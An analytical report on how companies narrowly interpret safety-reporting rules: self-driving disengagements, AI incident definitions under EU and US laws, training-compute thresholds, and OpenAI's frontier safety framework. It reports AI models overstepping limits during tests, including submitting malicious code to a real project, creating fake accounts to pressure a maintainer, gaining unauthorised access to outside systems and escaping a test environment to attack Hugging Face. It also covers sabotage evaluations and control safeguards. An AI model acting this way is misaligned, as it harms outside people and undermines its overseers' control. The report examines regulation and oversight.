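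The 2023 amendment included some changes that the industry had originally sought and that NHTSA had already agreed to informally, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). If companies acted on those agreements before NHTSA published them, their reports would have fallen short of the order as written. An outsider comparing the reports with the order would have seen what looked like narrow readings by several companies, even though NHTSA had approved them.

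Totals can also be too high. NHTSA warns that some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies can report the same crash.

### What California counted as a disengagement

California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to file an annual count of "disengagements", most of which caused no crash. The state's regulations defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control.

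The second half of that definition calls for judgement. Test drivers also take over because a road is closed, a shift has ended or they feel uneasy, and the company decided afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google listed 341 disengagements in its report for the 14 months to November 2015. When a driver had taken over as a precaution, its engineers replayed the moment in a simulator to help judge whether the car would have coped on its own.

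That is a careful method, and arguably a better measure of safety than counting every takeover by a nervous driver. But it makes companies impossible to compare. Suppose two companies each log 10,000 miles and 100 takeovers. One reports all 100, or one for every 100 miles. The other judges that only five were necessary for safety, and reports one for every 2,000 miles. The second company looks 20 times better, though the cars are identical. Journalists ranked companies on this figure, which gave every company a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

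A company could also avoid being counted by deciding that its cars were not autonomous. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit. It argued that state law did not cover the cars because they could not drive without a person monitoring them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber later obtained a permit.

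Tesla has relied on a similar distinction with more success. It told the department that Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system, so its customers' driving did not count as autonomous testing. For years it reported few autonomous miles or none. The state's definition supports Tesla reasonably well, since it excludes systems that need a human to monitor them. But a company can use software that it classes as driver assistance to develop a driverless car.

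NHTSA's order addresses Uber's argument by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, whether or not a safety operator is present. The order does not settle how to classify Level 2 software that its maker says will one day drive alone, but it also covers Level 2 systems, so the maker still has to report the serious crashes.

Uber's case also shows the value of an independent record. Its cars carried passengers on the streets, so the department could see what Uber had excluded. But when a company classes a takeover as unnecessary, that decision does not appear in any police report or passenger's account.

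### What the law counts as an AI incident

Lawmakers have since written incident rules for AI in general. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) and sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition, but the legislature amended it to follow California's closely.

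| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, except in some cases of deception | Largely as in California |
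| Causal link | Direct or indirect | The event must result in or cause the harm | Largely as in California |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Largely as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for critical infrastructure | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

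The EU's definition of a serious incident covers far more kinds of harm than California's SB 53, which is about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants could cause a serious incident under the EU's definition, but would fall far short of California's.

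The EU also treats causation more broadly. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission read "indirectly" to include harm that follows when a person acts on a system's output, as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment after software misreads a scan. American agencies applying the federal "principal basis" test have often reached the opposite result. A provider in the EU could still argue that the doctor would have made the same mistake unaided, but it must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof.

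The word "serious" leaves more room for interpretation. A provider has to decide whether an injury or property damage was bad enough to count, and it will often know less about the victim than the hospital or the insurer does. "Irreversible" is a stricter condition. If engineers repair a power cut after two days, a provider could argue that the disruption was reversible.

Medical devices provide some evidence of how such categories work for AI. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports for roughly 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system was not good enough to assess the devices' safety. One reason is that a model can get worse without anything breaking. If a hospital's patients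 differ from those in the training data, the software may miss more tumours while running exactly as designed. Staff may not notice, or may not think of it as a malfunction. Such a case can go unreported even if nobody reads the category narrowly, because the category was written with faulty hardware in mind.

No comparable figures exist yet for the new laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 has little to apply to. A low first count from California would not prove much, because very few events could meet SB 53's definition even on a broad reading.

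### The July 2026 test under each definition

One real event shows how much these definitions leave out. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

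In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to AISI, its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped the related tests. AISI published a report a week later.

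AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic says that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, since a maintainer who deals with fake accounts and hostile code has at least lost time. An incident definition has to settle whether such an impact counts as harm.

No regulator appears to have ruled on whether any of the three laws would have required a report, so the answers below are interpretations of the laws' wording.

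| Law | Reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Almost certainly not | None of the listed harms occurred, and the article covers high-risk systems, not a general-purpose model under test |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived a maintainer, not its developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not | The same, and the law was not yet in force |
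| New York RAISE Act, original text | Plausibly | It covered some autonomous behaviour that a user had not requested |

The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. That requirement fits Mythos 5 better than Article 73 does. The voluntary code of practice for those developers covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives them five days to file a first report. But an attempted attack that did no harm is probably not a serious breach, and the Act may not cover a test run by the British government.

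The closest fit under SB 53 is the clause on loss of control, which applies only if someone is killed or injured. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it does not apply here because it covers only deception aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring. It also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit that behaviour, though Anthropic could not easily use this exclusion, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and not whether the model would deceive strangers.

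New York's original text would have covered an incident in which a model autonomously did something its user had not requested, if this gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. A developer might have disputed the evidence by arguing that such a model was confused, and that the episode was weak evidence of what it would do to people it knew to be real. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, which makes confusion a weaker excuse and the case for reporting fairly strong.

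If that reading is right, the legislature's amendment removed this event from the category. Anthropic and AISI could have stayed silent without reading the definition narrowly, but both published. An attempted attack on a real software project is hardly trivial, though a definition that covered every near miss could flood regulators with trivial reports.

### Incidents that the company has not yet found

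Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of an event, so a company that does not search its records can report an event long after it happened without missing the deadline. Tesla's data fault delayed the start of its deadlines in this way if the company is right that it did not know about the crashes.

Anthropic had a similar experience with its own records. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR,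 an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search was large, but it relied on the developer's own model to recognise misconduct by related models. Anthropic also decides what counts as "similar or worse severity", and therefore which incidents the public hears about.

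The January incident probably did not meet California's definition, because Anthropic describes unauthorised access to systems and no injuries, so the disclosure was apparently voluntary. If the incident had met the definition, the 15 days would have started in August, about seven months after the event. The disclosure might have come even later if Anthropic had not been preparing the transcripts for METR.

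## Compute thresholds: what changes when the counting rule changes

A company is much less likely to overlook how much computing power it bought to train a model than an incident buried in millions of transcripts. Developers can still read the training compute category narrowly, because they train modern models in several stages and have to decide which stages to count.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

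Language models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call these laws the bedrock of compute thresholds because they let a regulator identify models that are likely to be capable before anyone has tested them.

A developer can also usually tell before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute is a single number, reasonably easy to estimate, that can stand in for both model size and the amount of training data. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

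The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models above it. No known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had already used the same number in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto message questioned whether the right test was the size and cost of a training run rather than a system's actual risks. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26.

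The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk". In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train and came from a handful of companies.

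| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Largely as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025 |
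| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | In force since August 2025 |

The Commission could not enforce the rules in the two EU rows until August 2026 (Marcelin, 2026, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, European Parliament). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

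The last row comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the number after deciding that several small models it had used for reference were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research. A text model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations therefore met the draft threshold but not the final one. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it still counts if it can do a wide range of tasks, and a model above it does not count if it only transcribes speech.

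### How to estimate training compute

The European Commission accepts two methods. The first, for large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, multiplies three numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

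The amount of training data can affect a model's compute more than its size does. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the threshold for general-purpose models. Another example, with only 600 million parameters, is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

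"Mixture of experts" models need more care because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, the formula should use 100 billion, since the unused parameters perform no operations. An outsider who knows only the advertised size would overestimate the compute tenfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

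Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 2.1 million seconds (about 24 days). At 40% utilisation they perform 8.4 × 10^24 operations, and at 50% they perform 1.05 × 10^25. Someone with the chip invoices and the training schedule could not tell whether the model was above the EU threshold without knowing U.

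### A model that crosses the line only on a full count

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens. Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text, takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 operations. The developer also uses AI to write extra training data ("synthetic data"), then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

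| Stage | Operations | Running total | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes, mostly |

The full total is 6% over the EU threshold. Leaving out the synthetic data lowers it to 9.6 × 10^24, and leaving out the reinforcement learning lowers it to 9.4 × 10^24, so either omission is enough to avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

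Synthetic data should be the easier case, because the Act's recitals name it. The guidelines count even the data that the developer generated and then discarded, so if it produced 100 samples and kept the best ten, it has to count all 100. But they exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discarded the results, and the difference between a rejected sample and a failed experiment is not always obvious. In this example, the developer would need to describe 60% of its synthetic data work as failed experiments to get down to the threshold. Alternatively, it could publish the data, which would take the whole 1.0 × 10^24 out of the count and give outsiders access to the data.

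The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name. They do set a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and any compute that directly updates its parameters. Reinforcement learning plainly qualifies, but not every part of it does. Suppose the 1.2 × 10^24 breaks down as follows:

- 0.3 × 10^24 for updating the model's parameters
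- 0.7 × 10^24 for generating the attempts it learns from
- 0.2 × 10^24 for training a separate "reward model" that grades them

The Commission excludes the training of reward models, so a careful developer would report 1.04 × 10^25, which is still over the threshold. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would report 9.7 × 10^24 and stay under it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since the model couldn't have learned without the attempts. It isn't absurd, though, because for general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer could apply that narrower definition to the wrong threshold, by mistake or by choice.

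The tolerance for error is a bigger problem than any of these exclusions. Developers may use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The true total here is only about 26% above the figure for pre-training alone, so a developer that ignored both later stages could say that its estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 was within the margin. The Commission would presumably reply that the margin is for things a developer can't measure precisely, not for stages it decided to skip. The guidelines require developers to document their assumptions, but they don't specify what happens when the threshold falls within the margin.

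Elsewhere, the guidelines prevent narrow readings quite effectively. All operations count equally, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic. Anything it does to a model after the main pre-training run starts counts as work on the same model, so renaming an update doesn't restart the count. The developer must also keep tracking the total after release, even though the recital on cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment".

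The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026.

California's law has almost the opposite gap. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. If every stage of the invented model were ten times larger, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 on a full count, but 9.6 × 10^25 if generating data is not part of "training". Only the full count would make it a frontier model in California. A developer could argue for the lower count in good faith, and I would not expect a court to find the answer obvious.

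### Notifying the Commission, or arguing first

A developer has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits (here 1.1 × 10^25) and explaining how it was calculated.

A developer that thinks its model is harmless can say so in the notification. It has to prove this, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safeguards it has added don't count as a reason. The developer of the invented model might well succeed, because "high-impact capabilities" means matching the most advanced models of the day, and a model barely over the threshold in 2026 probably doesn't. If the Commission agrees, it gives written reasons, and the developer has to notify it again if the facts change.

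This procedure shows the disagreement to a regulator. A developer that counts narrowly skips the procedure, because a total of 9.7 × 10^24 requires no notification and the calculation stays in the company's files. The Commission can designate a model itself and fine a developer that should have notified it, but the Commission first has to suspect that the count was wrong.

### When another company modifies the model

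Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says a company making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with a model developer's duties. The guidelines therefore treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

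A third of the invented model's 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP is about 3.5 × 10^24. A company that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the model has no new duties as a model provider. One that uses 4 × 10^24 becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the European Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

The original developer's count also affects its customers. Suppose the developer counts narrowly and treats the model as an ordinary one. The one-third rule then uses only the compute that directly updated the parameters, 8.7 × 10^24 in this example, so the modifier's limit falls to 2.9 × 10^24. The company that spent 3 × 10^24 is now a provider. Its new model inherits the compute behind the original weights, which brings the total above 10^25, so the company would probably have to send the notification that the original developer avoided.

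Keeping the original model's compute secret can have an even larger effect. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for one without, a hundred times less.

### Four ways to train less and still get a capable model

So far the only dispute has been over whether to count compute that was actually used. Writing in early 2025 with Biden's order and the AI Act in mind, Pistillo and Villalobos are more concerned with techniques that reduce compute while keeping the capability.

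| Technique | How it saves training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Improves a finished model with a short extra round of training | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one | Assume a saving of up to ten times |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
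| More compute at run time | The model does more work on each answer | Take run-time compute into account |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial compute. It was meant to fix Biden's order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. It would be rather lenient as a general rule, since the reinforcement learning in the invented model is 14.3% of pre-training compute and so would not count. California's later law is stricter because it sets no minimum.

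The EU's guidelines and the proposed repair differ most on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Under the repair, a regulator could treat a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations as if it had used up to 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission, writing five months later, excluded the compute used to train the teacher. It does count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if they stay private, but that is usually far smaller. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since one teacher can have dozens of students and it would be odd to count all of the teacher's training compute toward each of them. Still, a distilled model can fall well below the threshold even when its developer reads the guidelines correctly.

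The proposed range for expansion is too wide to be much use as a rule. An expanded model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.0 × 10^25 if the technique saved 20%, and as 3.3 × 10^25 if it saved 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Run-time compute is the hardest of the four to fix. By one estimate, a model can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer. For mathematics and coding, the estimate is that 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. Few people would pay for that much compute to answer everyday questions, but someone who wanted help with a single cyberattack might. The developer can't report run-time compute in a notification before training ends, because it depends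 on how much customers later choose to use.

### Whether compute still picks out the right models

These techniques support a broader criticism from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote. She argues that thresholds ignore many of the improvements that raise performance most, because those improvements don't add to training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter adds that a threshold encourages developers to tune models to fall below it without making them safer.

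Better algorithms have the same effect without anyone trying to avoid a rule. If improved methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a level that takes 1.06 × 10^25 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in three years. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it isn't clear in which direction it should. It would have to lower the number over time to keep covering models that pose the same level of danger, but raise it to cover only the most advanced models, which is what the Act's definition describes.

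To address this, an early draft of California's SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The legislature later dropped this test. It would have accounted for better algorithms, but it would have replaced a number with a judgement about expected performance, which the developer would have made first.

Defenders of thresholds, including the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, reply that compute is only meant as a first filter, which selects models for closer examination without settling how dangerous they are. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since testing can clear them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody examines a model below the threshold unless some other rule requires it. The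 EU has such a rule, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power.

### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, up from around 20 at the end of 2024. The count is probably from 2025 and must be higher now. The first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027, including only those it considers notable.

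Estimates like these can show roughly how many models a threshold covers, but they can't reveal when a developer has counted its compute narrowly. If a developer publishes its parameters and data, or its chips and training time, Epoch AI can use the formulas above. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. An unusually efficient model would then appear to have used more compute than it did, and no method of this kind could detect a 6% difference.

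The narrow counts described above would also change the result for relatively few models. With the invented model's mix of stages, counting only pre-training moves a model below the EU line when its full total is between 10^25 and about 1.26 × 10^25. A leading model at 10^26 is over the line however its developer counts. The range grows as developers use more compute in later stages. If reinforcement learning ever took as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would halve the total.

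Official records should be better evidence than outside estimates. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. If the Commission has published one, it is hard to find, and there is no obvious public record of notifications, contested classifications or designations. California doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals. A model's absence from public records is therefore another case of null compliance, and its developer may have notified the Commission without the public knowing.

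There seems to be no documented case of a developer avoiding a threshold by counting compute narrowly. The clearest example of narrowing is the Commission's own tenfold increase in the threshold for general-purpose models, which it made openly and explained. The rest of the evidence is analysis of what developers could do. Some may be undercounting, which would leave no public trace, but the largest developers have little to gain while their best models are so far above the thresholds.

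The EU became better placed to find out on 24 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expects developers to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, and that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents such developers and has seen the process from their side. The extra questions suggest that the Office has a working list of systemic-risk models, even if the public doesn't.

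The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not tell Euractiv who the recipients were (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that there were more than 30, mostly companies that had not been in informal contact with the Office. Those are sensible companies to ask, because a developer that believes it is below the threshold has less reason to get in touch. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Office asks a company how it calculated its total compute, the company will have to show which stages it left out.

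## Capability disclosures compared with companies' own frameworks

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to argue about which operations count. It has more discretion with a dangerous-capability threshold, because it usually writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Outsiders can still check whether its disclosures about a model match its own published framework.

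Companies set out those rules in a "frontier safety framework". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised governments that each would maintain and follow such a framework. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### How a framework turns a test result into a duty

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

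Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and reasons for major releases, and to describe the safeguards on any model above High. A model judged to be below High is therefore exempt from some of the disclosure as well as the safeguards.

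OpenAI's thresholds leave a lot to judgement. One route to High in cybersecurity is automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI decides what is reasonable. Even a numerical threshold may leave room for judgement. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If a generation used to take 20 weeks and now takes four, a company that waited three months to confirm the change would build about three more generations in that time. The framework also lists an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that is harder to measure.

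The choice of test also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares that coding model with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on three cybersecurity tests. The two did equally well on hacking puzzles. The newer model passed 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53%, and scored 90% on exploiting flaws in web applications, up from 87%. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it did not operate consistently enough, and OpenAI uses the web test to measure consistency. That test has 34 tasks with three attempts each, so the three-point gain is about three attempts out of 102. If the web test decided the classification, very little separated a model below High from one that OpenAI treated as High.

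When tests are inconclusive, a company must also decide whether to treat the model as dangerous until it has ruled the danger out, or as safe until someone proves otherwise. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, though the board of directors can reverse the decision.

### What the law makes binding

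SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds and how it applies safeguards. In the report on each new model, the developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under the framework and state how far outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

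A committee analysis from the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach". The state enforces what a company writes in its own framework rather than setting the thresholds itself, so a company can satisfy the law by reading its framework narrowly or by writing it vaguely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for developers to write a framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. METR (2025) turned the chapter into an example framework, in which a company identifies its risks, analyses them and decides which are acceptable. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks;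 harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Companies still define their own risk tiers.

These legal minimums have already led OpenAI to widen its categories. Its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework uses much lower figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

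The second document also leaves OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It need not do so if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the current one "similarly safe or safer" under the code. A company that releases models often could therefore skip many updates, though each new model would need its own report.

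### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI held back full automated access and limited the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals. These measures targeted people who might misuse the model.

For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at this level, the Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke both its framework and SB 53.

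OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and OpenAI said the model had not shown it.

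Both sides can point to the framework's text.

| Part of the framework | What it contains | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards and does not mention autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | A model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's controls | OpenAI's |
| Method for choosing safeguards | Staff first identify the plausible ways in which the harm could happen | OpenAI's |
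| Appendix on misaligned models | Lists lack of autonomy among the claims that can show the risk is low enough | Mostly the Midas Project's |

The text of the requirement does not limit it to autonomous models, although OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. If only an autonomous model could escape the company's controls, there is little point in guarding against escape by a model that isn't autonomous. Under the appendix, however, a company can satisfy the requirement by demonstrating that its model lacks autonomy, and the suggested evidence is a set of autonomy tests. On that reading, OpenAI did not necessarily need new safeguards, but it did need to demonstrate that its model lacked autonomy.

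OpenAI was not in a good position to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the model's system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability and had relied on substitutes. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's internal experts also judged that the model lacked the ability. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its recent models could work autonomously for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

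Outside testers produced mixed evidence. A US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and it had told the model to commit the sabotage. The model also solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

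OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It had no robust test of autonomy either, but treated that ability as absent. If it had handled autonomy the same way as cybersecurity, either reading of the text would have triggered the safeguards.

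Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three follow AI safety closely and often criticise the companies, so they are not neutral. OpenAI's reading was narrow but arguable. To its credit, the company published that reading with the model without waiting for a complaint, which left a written exclusion decision of a kind that is usually missing. But it gave the explanation only at release, when staff were already using the model internally.

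### What officials did, and what happened to the sentence

No official appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different event. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Attorney General of California alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But the statutes cited at the head of the complaint are the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. No court has tested these allegations.

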